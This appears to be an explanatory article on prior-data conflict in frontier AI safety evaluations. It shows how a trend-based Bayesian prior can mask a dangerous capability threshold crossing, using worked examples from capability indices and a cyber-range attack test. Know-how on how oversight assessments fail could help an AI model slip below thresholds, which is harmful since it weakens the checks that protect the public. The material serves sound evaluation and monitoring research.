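# Prior-data conflict when a new AI model breaks from predicted capability trends

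## How a capability trend becomes a prior for a new model

Prior-data conflict occurs when an analyst's expectation and the data are so far apart that they can hardly both be right. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, which expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them as data come in. In the assessment of advanced AI models, the expectation often comes from a trend. Measured capabilities have grown fairly regularly for long stretches, so an evaluator has some idea of how a new model will score before testing it. If the model scores far higher, the evaluator has to decide how much of the old expectation to keep. This decision matters most near a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

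### Thresholds and the tests behind them

Many of the thresholds now in use come from companies' own safety policies. Twelve companies published such policies after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them against risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for rules under which a company tracks a measurable indicator of risk and must have a matching level of protection in place if the indicator reaches a set level. California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it.

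The highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's current policy, for example, is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at "High", one level lower. After further tests the company concluded that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links that finding to stronger safeguards during development and before release. In November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber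 With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

"Cannot rule out" is in effect a statement about probability. Evaluators need such statements because no test shows them a model's true capability, meaning the score it would get on a capability scale if testing were error-free and drew out everything it can do. A real score differs from true capability partly by luck. The evaluator uses only a sample of the tasks the test could have included, and the model's answers are partly random, so it may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Suppose a model would solve half of all tasks of a certain kind. Its score on 25 independent tasks has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of 10 percentage points. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so on 100 tasks it is still 5 points.

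Tasks are seldom independent. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests models on 228 software tasks, which fall into 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that models tend to succeed or fail on tasks in the same family together. The suite therefore provides less information than 228 independent tasks would.

Trials with human participants are even harder to enlarge. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run trials to measure how much a model's help raises people's scores on written biological protocols, and it treats a doubling as the signal of concern. Scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that these figures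 come from small samples and lack confidence intervals, so both the rise toward 2 and the later dip may be noise.

### From prior and test to a crossing probability

Bayes' rule combines a noisy test result with what the evaluator knew beforehand. Here, θ is the new model's true capability and y is its test result. The evaluator starts with a trend prior, p(θ), which is a probability distribution for θ derived from earlier models before the new one is tested. The rule multiplies this prior by the likelihood, p(y | θ), which is how probable the observed result is for each possible value of θ.

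p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)

Rescaling the left-hand side so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior distribution, which is the evaluator's view after the test. The posterior probability that θ exceeds the threshold c is the crossing probability, P(θ > c | y). A developer could, for instance, require safeguards whenever the crossing probability exceeds 5%.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues for quantitative thresholds, so that people can see when they are approaching one. It proposes using Bayesian networks (webs of linked probabilities) to combine test results and other evidence about attackers and harms into one estimate.

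When both prior and likelihood are normal distributions, the bell-shaped curves of elementary statistics, the calculation reduces to a weighted average. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the test have standard error σ. Then

posterior mean = (m/τ² + y/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

The estimate weights the forecast and the test result in proportion to their precision, which is one over the variance. It therefore falls closer to the forecast when the prior is narrow and closer to the result when the test is precise. The weights depend only on τ and σ, which the evaluator fixes before seeing the test result y.

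### The scales on which the lines run

Measuring a capability trend requires a scale that can compare models from different years. A single benchmark doesn't work for long, because weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near the top. Two scales avoid this problem in different ways.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles the one examination boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, choosing all the values together to fit the known results as closely as possible. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can therefore be compared, provided that results from other models link their benchmarks.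 The units are arbitrary, and the scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, by the same method with internal benchmarks added (*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*), and warns that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

METR's time horizon has units that anyone can understand. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR times software engineers on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve for the chance of success as tasks get longer:

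log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are the parameters to fit. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side equals zero. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters fit a straight line to their logarithms.

Equal steps along that line need not be equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The suite is also running out of tasks that the best models fail. Anterola and colleagues judged it close to saturation by May 2026 and therefore preferred the ECI.

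Neither scale directly measures a dangerous capability. A trend line on the ECI forecasts general ability, while a threshold like OpenAI's "Critical" describes attacks in words, so someone has to decide which score matches the description. That is often hard because, as Stelling and colleagues found, policies tend to use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. For the automation of AI research, Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the threshold in terms of the trend itself. Their proposed rule counts the threshold as crossed when a company's scores rise at least five times as fast as its baseline trend over at least three months.

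### What a trend prior can be built from

The most common starting point is a line through earlier models' scores over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves, including a straight line, to the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and two other measures, then checked how well each curve predicted models released after the fitting period. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a straight line to October 2028, but cautioned that such a forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend.

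Even when fitting a straight line, an evaluator must choose whether to use one company's models or the whole industry's, every release or only those that set records, and two years of data or six. The time window matters especially when the aim is to detect acceleration. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed window because a rolling one keeps adding recent, faster progress to the baseline. If progress speeds up steadily, the new model may then never look unusual, however fast progress has become.

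An evaluator can also base the prior on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, by relating earlier scores to compute and reading off the predicted score for the new model. This helps when a developer has just trained a far larger model than before, which a trend based only on dates would miss. However, the data needed are limited. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind such forecasts, found that records of capability were only sparsely linked to records of resources, that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale, and that many observations depended on a few sources. Developers are better placed than outsiders to use this method because they know their own compute figures.

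The simplest prior takes the predecessor's score, adds the usual step between generations and allows for the usual variation in that step. Developers reason informally along these lines. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's CB-2 level, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. It reached this conclusion in part because the model "differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1", an earlier model already below that level, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 there. Anthropic based this comparison on test results for both models, whereas a prior built from the predecessor would place the new model near the old one before any testing.

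Lastly, a prior can come from the developer's own expectation, which can draw on knowledge that no public trend contains. Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress that the company either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declares this threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Expectation alone can evidently be enough for a developer to declare a threshold met,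 so it matters who sets the prior.

### How wide the prior should be

A line gives the prior its centre. The width comes from a textbook formula for the standard error of predicting one new point from a fitted line:

SE = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

In this formula, n is the number of earlier models, x₀ is the new model's release date, x̄ is the average release date of the earlier models, Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between their release dates and x̄, and s is the typical scatter of their scores around the line.

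Under the root, 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. These two terms alone give the standard error of the line itself. The 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, since it will land a little above or below the line, as earlier models did. More data shrink the other terms towards zero but not the 1, so a prediction for one model is always less certain than the line through its predecessors.

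Epoch AI publishes the figures with which to try this out. Its table lists thirteen reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that each set a new ECI record, from o1-mini in September 2024 at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at 162.5. An ordinary least-squares line through them, which is a calculation from the table and not Epoch AI's own forecast, rises by about 14 points a year, with s = 1.16. For a record-setting model released on 3 September 2026 it predicts 165.3. The line has a standard error of 0.70 there, and the prediction for a single new model has one of 1.35, nearly twice as much. In 95% intervals that is 163.7 to 166.8 for the line and 162.3 to 168.3 for the model. (With so few points the exact interval uses Student's t distribution, whose tails are heavier than the normal's.)

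A prior built from such an interval is somewhat too wide if the evaluator uses the whole prediction error as its standard deviation. The scatter s includes both real differences between models and errors in measuring them, but the prior should describe only true capability, because the likelihood separately accounts for measurement error in the new test. Using the whole prediction error therefore counts some of the noise twice. For a safety decision, a prior that is too wide is usually better than one that is too narrow, since it gives more weight to the test.

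Both intervals omit a much larger uncertainty, which is whether the trend still holds. The formula assumes that the new model comes from the same process as the old ones, with the same slope and scatter. A tight fit to past data doesn't show that the trend will continue, because a new training method can move the next model off the line without changing any of the earlier points, as happened when reasoning models arrived in 2024. An interval of plus or minus three points is therefore valid only if the trend holds, and an evaluator who uses it as the full prior is treating that as certain.

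### A running example

In this invented example, scores are in index points relative to the forecast, so 0 is the score the trend predicts for the new model. The prior for true capability is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the capability threshold is 5. The test has a standard error of 2, roughly what Epoch AI's published intervals imply for recent frontier models. At 14 points a year, progress from the forecast to the threshold would take a little over four months.

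Before the test, the probability that the model lies above the threshold is about 0.006, since 5 is two and a half standard deviations above the prior mean. The test result is 1, slightly better than the forecast. The prior and the test are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between them, at 0.5. The posterior variance is 1 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41. The threshold is now (5 − 0.5) / 1.41 = 3.18 standard deviations above the posterior mean, and the probability that the model lies above it is about 0.0007.

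With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the same result would have given a crossing probability of about 0.023. The trend-based prior reduces that figure by a factor of about thirty. The reduction seems reasonable here because the trend and the new result both place the model well below the threshold.

The case for using a prior is clearest when chance inflates a test result. Suppose the model's true capability is 1. About one time in six, the test will return 3 or more by chance. At a result of 3, the flat-prior evaluator computes a crossing probability of 16% and, under a 5% rule, imposes safeguards on a model that is well below the threshold. The evaluator with the trend prior gets a posterior mean of 1.5 and a crossing probability of 0.7%. As long as new models do follow the trend, the prior reduces the estimate's typical error from 2 points to 1.41, as much as doubling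 the number of independent tasks in the test suite would. This can save considerable time and money when a test needs expert participants or weeks of specialist work.

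## What prior-data conflict is and how it can hide a threshold crossing

The trend prior in the running example helps as long as new models follow the trend. Suppose the next one does not, and its test result is 8, eight points above the forecast and three above the threshold. The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 0.93 based on the test alone and 0.006 based on the prior alone. Bayes' rule combines the two into a crossing probability of 0.24, so an evaluator who reads only the final figure will conclude that the model is probably still below the threshold. This is masking, in which the prior keeps the crossing probability low although the test data alone would make it high.

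### What counts as a conflict

*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) gives the usual definition. A Bayesian analyst supplies a prior and a sampling model, which gives the probability of each possible data set for each value of the unknown quantity. In capability testing, the sampling model is the measurement model that produces the likelihood. A prior-data conflict exists when the sampling model is sound but the prior puts most of its weight on values that make the observed data surprising and almost none on values that would explain the data well.

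The result of 8 fits this definition. About 95% of the prior lies between −3.9 and 3.9, which does not overlap with the range for the result, since a score of 8 would be unsurprising only if the true capability were between about 4.1 and 11.9.

A result can be far from the forecast without conflicting with it. Evans and Moshonov note that an estimate can lie far out in the tail of the prior while the likelihood is broad enough to overlap with the prior. If the test had a standard error of 8 instead of 2, a model exactly on trend would score at least 8 points above the forecast about one time in six, so such a score would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

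Unlike a prior-data conflict, a failed measurement model makes the data surprising for every possible value of the quantity being measured. METR's time-horizon curve, for instance, assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If a new model solved most five-hour tasks and failed most five-minute ones, no time horizon would fit its results. The evaluator would have to fix the test or the curve before comparing the model with the trend. Evans (2007), in *Comment*, therefore has the analyst check the sampling model first and look for a prior-data conflict only if that model has not failed.

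Ordinary surprise is much more common than conflict. A forecast and a test are separate sources of information, so they normally differ somewhat. In the running example, a result of 3 is one and a half standard errors above the forecast, but many capability values are compatible with both. Chance can occasionally produce a much larger gap, and evaluators cannot tell from a single result whether it has. Surprise and conflict differ in degree, which evaluators can measure with a p-value.

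Conflict is also easy to confuse with sensitivity, where changing the prior changes the conclusion. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) trace sensitivity to two possible causes, a conflict or uninformative data. To distinguish the two, they raise the prior and the likelihood separately to a power α close to 1 and check how the posterior changes. A power below 1 weakens the component and a power above 1 strengthens it. Raising a normal distribution to the power α multiplies its standard deviation by 1/√α.

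Larger changes make the effect easier to see in the running example. With α = 0.5 on the prior, the posterior mean rises from 4 to 5.3. With α = 0.5 on the likelihood, it falls to 2.7. The estimate depends heavily on both components because the prior supports a lower value and the test supports a higher one. Now suppose the test had a standard error of 20 and so provided almost no information. Weakening the prior by the same amount would widen the posterior standard deviation from 2.0 to 2.8, but doubling the weight of the test would barely change it. The conclusion would then depend on the prior even without a conflict, because the evaluator has little other information. The R package *bayprior* (2026) therefore treats conflict and sensitivity as separate diagnostics.

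Some Bayesians see no need to check for conflict when a prior expresses someone's sincere beliefs, since a conflict would not oblige that person to change them. Evans and Moshonov agree that the person may keep the prior, but think it is still useful to know that a conflict exists and how it affects the conclusions, particularly when other people will use the results. This applies to capability assessments, since regulators and customers rely on them and may not share the developer's expectations.

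### Gelman's objection

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to the term in a blog post titled *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model*. On this view, the conflict is between two sets of assumptions. Interpreting test scores requires assuming how they relate to the quantity of interest, and forecasting requires assuming that past cases are relevant to the new one.

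His example is a dispute about schools in Mississippi, where fourth-grade reading scores rose strikingly after a policy change about a decade ago. Many earlier claims of dramatic improvement in education turned out to be artefacts of selection or manipulated data. The sceptical prior and the favourable reading of the data each depend on an assumption that could be wrong. The prior treats the Mississippi policy as a random draw from the population of school reforms, so that the record of earlier claims counts against it. The favourable reading treats the scores as unbiased measurements of a series that would have stayed roughly flat without the reform.

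Capability testing relies on similar assumptions. The prior assumes that the trend still holds, and the likelihood assumes that the score equals true capability plus a chance error of known size. Test answers that leaked into the training data would break the second assumption by raising the score without raising true capability.

An analyst who follows Evans's order of checks has already looked for faults in the data model before speaking of a conflict, which answers part of this objection. But in the running example that check cannot find a fault, because a single score of 8 fits a true capability of 8 perfectly, and any other score would fit some other value equally well. A score inflated by the test therefore looks exactly like one produced by a real jump in capability. To find the fault, an evaluator needs evidence beyond the summary score, such as results on individual tasks or records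 of what the model did.

The objection matters in practice because changing the prior and changing the likelihood have opposite effects. Gelman suggests replacing the normal prior, the normal likelihood or both with t distributions, which make large deviations more probable, and being open about the change. Changing only the prior moves the estimate towards the test result and makes the model look more dangerous, while changing only the likelihood moves it towards the forecast and makes the model look safer. The evaluator cannot tell from the size of the conflict which change is right. The term "prior-data conflict" remains useful as long as it is not taken to mean that the data must be correct and the prior mistaken.

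### How the calculation averages the conflict away

Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, warn that "conflicting information should not be combined thoughtlessly". The standard calculation combines it all the same. With a normal prior and a normal likelihood, the precision-weighted formula gives

posterior mean = (0/4 + 8/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4

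posterior standard deviation = √(1 / (1/4 + 1/4)) = √2 ≈ 1.41

The threshold is then (5 − 4) / 1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations above the posterior mean, so the posterior probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.24.

The algebra behind the formula shows where the disagreement goes. Multiplying two normal curves means adding their exponents, and the sum can be rearranged as

(θ − m)²/τ² + (θ − y)²/σ² = (θ − μ)²/v + (y − m)²/(τ² + σ²)

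where μ and v are the posterior mean and variance. The first term on the right gives the posterior its shape. The second contains the gap between result and forecast, y − m, but not θ, so it multiplies the whole curve by a constant. That constant is exp(−½ (y − m)²/(τ² + σ²)), which equals 0.94 for a result of 1 and 0.018 for a result of 8. The small value reflects how badly forecast and result agree. Bayes' rule then rescales the curve so that the probabilities add up to one, and the constant cancels.

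The test result affects only the posterior mean. The posterior standard deviation depends only on τ and σ, so it stays at 1.41 no matter how far the result is from the forecast.

| Test result | Crossing probability, test alone | Posterior mean | Posterior SD | Crossing probability, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.41 | 0.04 |
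| 8 | 0.93 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 5 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.9998 | 6 | 1.41 | 0.76 |

Someone who sees only the posterior cannot tell that anything is wrong. If the forecast had been 4 and the test had returned 4, the evaluator would have got the same mean, standard deviation and crossing probability. In Gelman's example, a prior centred on 0 and a result of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, give a posterior centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, "with no red flags". Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, call the effect "a false sense of certainty". A small posterior variance normally means the analyst knows the quantity well, but in a conflict it is unclear whether to trust the prior or the observations.

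The compromise posterior has a 95% interval of 1.2 to 6.8, which excludes both the forecast and the test result. Its centre, 4, lies two standard deviations from each. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) calls such a compromise an ineffective way to resolve a conflict, and favours a posterior that discards the prior and follows the data. That preference rests on what the paper describes as a strong assumption, that the data model is right and the data are trustworthy. An evaluator with a surprising capability score does not yet know whether this assumption holds.

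Averaging gives the right answer, 0.24, if the evaluator believes every part of both models, including the thin tails of the prior. But a trend prior seldom deserves that much confidence. A normal curve with standard deviation 2 gives a jump of 8 points or more a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and a dozen or so earlier AI models are too few to show that such jumps are that rare. The evaluator probably chose the curve because it fits the middle of the data and makes the calculation easy, but in a conflict its far tail determines the answer.

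Whether masking changes a decision depends on the developer's decision rule. A developer that requires safeguards whenever the crossing probability exceeds 0.05 would still act on 0.24. It would not act on a score of 5, which lies exactly on the threshold, because the combined probability is then only 0.04. Under this rule, the trend prior raises the score that triggers safeguards from 1.7 to about 5.4. If the developer acted only when a crossing was more likely than not, the prior would raise that score from 5 to 10.

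### How more data ends the masking

As test data accumulate, the likelihood narrows and the prior loses influence. In the normal case, the crossing probability passes one half when the posterior mean passes the threshold. If the result stays at 8, this requires

8 × 4 / (4 + σ²) > 5

which holds when σ² is below 2.4, or σ below about 1.55. The original test had σ² = 4. Since the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of independent tasks, the evaluator needs 4/2.4, or about 1.7 times as many. A suite of 60 tasks would have to grow to 100. With twice the original number the crossing probability is 0.61, and with four times as many it is 0.94.

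The extra tasks also help if the first result was partly luck. Suppose the model's true capability is 4, and a second batch as large as the first returns a score of 4. The combined result falls to 6, and the crossing probability drops from 0.24 to 0.19. The posterior mean stays at 4, but the evaluator has more reason to trust it because the forecast and the result are closer together.

Evans and Moshonov consider collecting more data a scientifically justifiable response to a conflict, but they find it hard to justify adjusting the prior merely to remove the conflict. When more data are unavailable, they suggest repeating the analysis with a noninformative prior, such as a flat one, and checking whether the results differ enough to matter in practice. In the running example, the difference between 0.93 and 0.24 clearly matters. With sixteen times as many tasks and the same result of 8, the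 trend would have failed just as badly, but both priors would give a crossing probability above 0.999, so the evaluator could ignore the conflict when deciding about safeguards.

The calculation is for independent tasks, so new tasks from families already in the suite add less information than the same number of independent tasks would. Adding tasks also doesn't correct an error that affects all of them. If leaked answers inflate every score by the same amount, a larger suite makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong value.

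### Six successes in ten attempts

Masking can be stronger when a test consists of a few long attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The network is small and undefended, and the model starts with access to it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

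The count of 6 in 10 is real, but the prior and the threshold in this example are invented. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards if a model's true completion rate is above 25%, and the evaluator expects a rate of about 5% from the trend. The beta distribution is a convenient prior for a rate, and it behaves like a record of earlier attempts. Beta(2, 38) has a mean of 5% and is equivalent to 40 earlier attempts with 2 successes. Under this prior, the probability that the rate is above 25% is about 0.0002.

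Updating means adding the new successes and failures to the two numbers, which turns Beta(2, 38) into Beta(8, 42). As Walter and Coolen explain, the posterior mean is again a weighted average, with weights proportional to the strength of the prior and the number of observations:

posterior mean = (40/50) × 0.05 + (10/50) × 0.60 = 0.16

Although the model completed the attack in most of its attempts, an evaluator with the trend prior puts the probability that its true rate exceeds 25% at only about 0.05. With a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the probability is 0.99. An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Anterola and colleagues, and for that result the probability is 0.003 with the trend prior and 0.71 with the flat prior.

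Again, the posterior doesn't show the conflict. A forecast of 17.5%, written as Beta(7, 33), followed by one success in ten attempts would also give Beta(8, 42). Unlike in the normal case, the spread of a beta distribution changes with its mean, but it still depends only on the combined totals, not on how far the forecast and the attempts disagreed.

The invented prior is not unusually strict. Four earlier models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 Codex, made 45 attempts at this range and never completed it, according to results compiled by Anterola and colleagues. An evaluator who started with a flat prior and counted those 45 failures as the new model's own would get a crossing probability of only 0.007 after the six successes. This assumes that the new model has the same completion rate as the old ones, which is what the test is meant to determine.

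More attempts would weaken the masking here too. If the success rate stayed at 60%, the crossing probability under the Beta(2, 38) prior would be about 0.36 after 20 attempts and 0.57 after 25. These attempts are long, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in its range experiments.

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for this range that uses no prior. A model would need stronger safeguards if the lower end of an exact confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, with the number of attempts and the token budget fixed in advance. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.88, so the model meets the condition whatever the trend predicted. However, a single completion also meets it. One success in 10 attempts gives an interval that starts at about 0.003, so the rule could require stronger safeguards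 for a model that completes the attack only once in several hundred attempts.

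## Checking a test result against what the prior predicted

The standard check for prior-data conflict compares the actual test result with the prior predictive distribution, which describes the results an evaluator would expect given the prior and the measurement model. This shows whether the forecast allowed for such a result. Apart from a fixed factor, the height of the distribution at the observed result is the constant that cancels out of Bayes' rule, which reflects how badly the forecast and the result agree.

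The statistician George Box proposed this use of the predictive distribution in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He split a Bayesian model into two parts:

p(θ) × p(y | θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y)

The prior predictive distribution, p(y), is for criticising the model, and the posterior, p(θ | y), is for estimating the unknown quantity.

A posterior is calculated on the assumption that the model is right, so it cannot also test that model. Box (1982) therefore held that model criticism needs a frequentist justification, meaning a comparison with the data the model would produce over many repetitions. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, said that an analyst should draw conclusions from the posterior only after checks on the predictive distribution have failed to discredit the model.

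### The check step by step

Before the test, the evaluator works out which results to expect. A general method is simulation: draw a true capability from the prior, draw a test result for a model with that capability, and repeat this thousands of times. When the prior and the test error are both normal, there is also a formula, because the two variances add up:

y ~ Normal(m, τ² + σ²)

In the running example, the prior and the test each have a standard deviation of 2, so the predictive standard deviation is √(4 + 4) = 2.83.

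After the test, the evaluator locates the result in this distribution and reports a tail probability, the probability of a result at least as far from the forecast:

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(|y − m| / √(τ² + σ²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A result of 8 is 2.83 predictive standard deviations above the forecast (the figure repeats only because 8 is the square of 2.83), which gives p = 0.005. A result of 6 gives 0.034, and a result of 3 gives 0.29. With the conventional cut-off of 0.05, the evaluator would flag the 8 and the 6 but not the 3.

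The formula divides by the predictive standard deviation rather than the prior's. Dividing by the prior's would put the result of 8 four standard deviations from the mean and treat all of the test's error as capability.

A p-value of 0.005 means that if the trend still held, a result at least this far from the forecast would occur in 0.5% of cases. It is not the probability that the trend still holds. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats such p-values as measures of surprise, not evidence. They are still useful because their distribution is known in advance. If the prior and the measurement model are right and the results are continuous, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

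For priors with unusual shapes, Evans and Moshonov define the p-value as the probability of a result whose predictive density is no higher than that of the observed one. Suppose an evaluator expects a model either to stay on trend or to jump by 12 points, with little in between. A result of 6 would be close to the average forecast but still surprising, and this definition would give it a small p-value. They also recommend plotting the predictive distribution and marking the observed result on it.

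### Which part of the data to compare

Box compared the whole data set with its predictive distribution, whereas Evans and Moshonov use only a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity, and minimal if it condenses the data as far as possible while still doing so. For ten independent attempts at a task, the number of successes is minimal sufficient for the success rate, because the order of the successes adds no information about that rate. For independent, normally distributed task scores with a known spread, the average score is minimal sufficient.

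Evans and Moshonov prove that, given the value of a sufficient statistic, the distribution of everything else in the data does not depend on the prior. The rest therefore cannot reveal a conflict with the prior, but including it in the check can hide one. Suppose the 8 in the running example is an average over 100 tasks whose scores each have a standard deviation of 20. Box's version adds two quantities in standardised units. The first is the squared distance of the average from the forecast, which is 8, and the second is the squared scatter of the task scores around their average, which should be about 99, give or take 14. The total of about 107 is unremarkable for 100 tasks and gives p ≈ 0.3, although the average alone gives 0.005. Evans and Jang (2011), in *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict*, show that for normally distributed data, as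 the sample grows, the p-value for the full data becomes equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the prior is.

The leftover data, such as the order of successes and failures, can help check the measurement model. Four failures followed by six successes would cast some doubt on the assumption that the attempts are independent, whatever anyone had expected of the model. Evans and Moshonov put this check first because changing the prior cannot fix an analysis in which no capability value fits the data. A faulty measurement model can also produce a false sign of prior-data conflict. If an evaluator calculates a standard error of 2 by treating all tasks as independent, but related tasks make the true error 4, the correct p-value for a result of 8 is 0.07, not 0.005.

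The same check works for counts. In the cyber-range example, the invented prior of Beta(2, 38) predicts a 63% chance of no successes in ten attempts, a 27% chance of exactly one, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of six or more. The posterior crossing probability for this result was only 0.05, so the check reveals a conflict that would have been easy to miss from that probability alone. Even the earlier checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 give p = 0.023, although their posterior crossing probability was only 0.003.

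The evaluator also has to choose a testing plan beforehand, because the predictive distribution depends on it. Evans and Moshonov compare making a fixed number of attempts with testing until a set number of successes. The same successes and failures lead to the same posterior under both plans, but the p-values can differ.

### Looking only for upward surprises

A two-sided check treats results 8 points above and 8 points below the forecast as equally surprising. For a capability threshold, only a high score suggests that the model may be more dangerous than expected, so there is a good case for a one-sided check. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) gives both forms, with the two-sided p-value equal to twice the smaller tail probability. Some statistical software also reports both, such as *conflict_disbayes*, a function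 for checking estimates of disease rates. In the cyber-range example, the check is automatically one-sided because even zero successes would be an ordinary result.

For the result of 8, the one-sided p-value is 0.002. More importantly, a one-sided check starts flagging high scores at about 4.7, while a two-sided check starts at about 5.5. This matters to a developer who requires safeguards when the crossing probability exceeds 5%, which happens at a score of about 5.4 with the trend prior. Every high score that the two-sided check flags would already have triggered the safeguards. The one-sided check also flags scores between 4.7 and 5.4, where the averaging keeps the crossing probability below 5%.

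The evaluator has to choose which direction to check before seeing the result. Checking whichever side the result fell on raises the false-flag rate from 5% to 10%. An unexpectedly low score still deserves some attention, since the test may have failed to draw out what the model can do.

### Why passing the check proves little

The check is least useful when the test is noisy. Suppose the test result is again 8, but the standard error is 6. The predictive standard deviation is √(4 + 36) = 6.3, and p = 0.21, so the evaluator does not flag a conflict. Yet the crossing probability is 0.69 based on the test alone and 0.01 after combining the test with the trend prior.

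| Standard error of the test | Two-sided p-value for a result of 8 | Crossing probability, test alone | Crossing probability, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Further down the table, the prior comes to dominate the combined estimate and the p-value rises past the cut-off. Both changes happen because the tests get noisier. A noisier test's likelihood overlaps more with the prior, so a weak test cannot conflict with a strong prior. An evaluator who reports "the check found no conflict" after such a test has learned almost nothing about whether the trend held.

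An evaluator can calculate beforehand how likely the check is to detect a shift in the trend. Nott and colleagues move the centre of the prior, generate results from the moved prior and calculate how often the check flags them. In the running example, if the whole trend had moved up by 8 points, their formula gives a two-sided check an 81% chance of flagging the result with a standard error of 2, but only a 24% chance with a standard error of 6. Publishing this detection rate next to the p-value would help readers judge whether a pass is good evidence that the prior still holds.

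With more data the check improves, and Evans and Jang establish what it improves towards. Under fairly general conditions, the p-value converges to the probability, under the prior, of values no more plausible than the true one. For a normal prior this is

2 × (1 − Φ(|θ_true − m| / τ))

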